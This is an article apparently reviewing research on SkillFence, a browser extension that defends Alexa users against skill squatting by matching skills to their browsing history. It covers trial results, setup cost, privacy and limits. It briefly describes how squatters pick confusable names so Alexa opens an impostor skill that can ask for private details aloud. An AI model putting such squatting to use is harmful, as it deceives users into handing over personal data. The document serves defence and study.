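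SkillFence's larger benefit was making ordinary use more reliable. Correct openings rose by 57, from 194 to 251, while wrong openings fell by only 17, so the other 40 correct openings must have come from requests that previously opened nothing. Nobody published a squatting skill for this trial, so it measured only accidental confusion among existing skills. A deliberate squatter would choose a name that Alexa often confuses with the target, which would probably make wrong openings more common without SkillFence. The trial doesn't show how many of these SkillFence would prevent.

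### The missing links

The researchers looked for links to the 3,659 Alexa skills that let users connect an account, since these are the most attractive targets. Of these, 2,496 listed a usable website of their own. Google searches found links to 404 skills, and a commercial service that tracks links between websites brought the total to 474, or 13% of the 3,659.

A company can fix this by adding one link to its website. Hooda and colleagues persuaded the developers of OurGroceries, a shopping-list service, to add the link, and they argue that Amazon could require everyone to do the same. They also recommend that Amazon check whether developers own the websites they list. Amazon's add-on policy, updated in July 2026, requires web addresses that work and documents that support trademark claims, but not a link back or proof that the developer owns the website. An impostor could meet the first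 requirement by listing the real company's web addresses, so the protection depends on how carefully reviewers check the documents.

SkillFence can't help with a skill that has no related website or phone app to link it to. Many people who ask for "sleep sounds" or "cat facts" have never used a related service elsewhere, so SkillFence finds no match in their history. It is better suited to banks, shops and fitness services, where a squatter could also do more harm.

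### An hour of setup and access to browsing history

SkillFence takes about an hour to set up, though most of the setup runs in the background. Disabling one skill takes 3.08 seconds on average, including a two-second pause so that Amazon doesn't mistake the extension for a bot and log the user out. Later updates take a few minutes at most.

Protecting a user against every similar name in the store could take much longer. About 5% of all pairs in the graph are within 400 of each other, so its 51,964 skills have roughly 2,600 neighbours each on average. At about 1,170 skills an hour, disabling that many would take more than two hours for a single matched skill. The researchers probably disabled neighbours only among the 3,659 account-linking skills, but a squatting skill doesn't need account linking, because it can ask for private details aloud. Hooda and colleagues suggest that Amazon let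 users enable or disable many skills at once, which would remove most of the delay.

Users must also give the extension access to their browsing history, which can reveal a great deal. *Why We Still Can't Browse in Peace* (2020) examined two weeks of browsing by about 52,000 Firefox users and confirmed earlier findings that people's browsing profiles are highly distinctive and stable. SkillFence limits the risk by downloading the whole list of verified skills, about 5 MB, and comparing it with the history on the user's own computer, so its server receives no information about which websites the user visited. However, a newly enabled skill still suggests to Amazon that the user visits that company's website or has its app.

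The user still has to trust whoever maintains the extension. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) describes an extension that reads history through the same Chrome feature and sends it to an attacker. A dishonest or compromised version of SkillFence could do the same with the permission the user had already given.

### New services and shared speakers

SkillFence has no evidence about a service a person is trying for the first time. In most cases Alexa will choose a skill as it would have without SkillFence, so the user is no worse off. But if the new service's name is close to that of a skill the person already uses, SkillFence may have disabled the new service's skill, and the user would have to enable it again. Hooda and colleagues argue that this extra step can warn users that they may be opening the wrong skill. However, they did not observe people using SkillFence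 in daily life, so it is unclear whether users would understand the warning or just think Alexa was broken.

A family that shares one Alexa account could have similar trouble, because SkillFence could disable a skill that one person wants based on another person's browsing history. SkillFence also has no clear way to handle two genuine services with similar names when the household uses both. Hooda and colleagues say they would need more information from Amazon to determine how Alexa treats several enabled skills.

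### Dependence on the Alexa of 2022

SkillFence relies on Alexa preferring an enabled skill to a disabled one. The researchers found this by experiment, and Amazon could change it without notice. Users of Alexa+ can still enable and disable original skills by voice or in the Alexa+ Store, according to Amazon's *Turn Alexa Skills On or Off*, but the page doesn't explain whether enabling a skill makes the assistant more likely to choose it.

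The old results are harder to apply to the newer add-ons, because customers can use some of these without naming a service. In those cases there may be no similar-sounding add-ons to disable, but evidence about which companies a person uses could still help Alexa+ choose between two services that offer the same thing.

Amazon may be able to get that evidence without reading anyone's browsing history, because customers can link their existing accounts to add-ons. However, a linked account shows which company a customer uses only after the customer has found the genuine add-on. SkillFence was designed to help customers find it.
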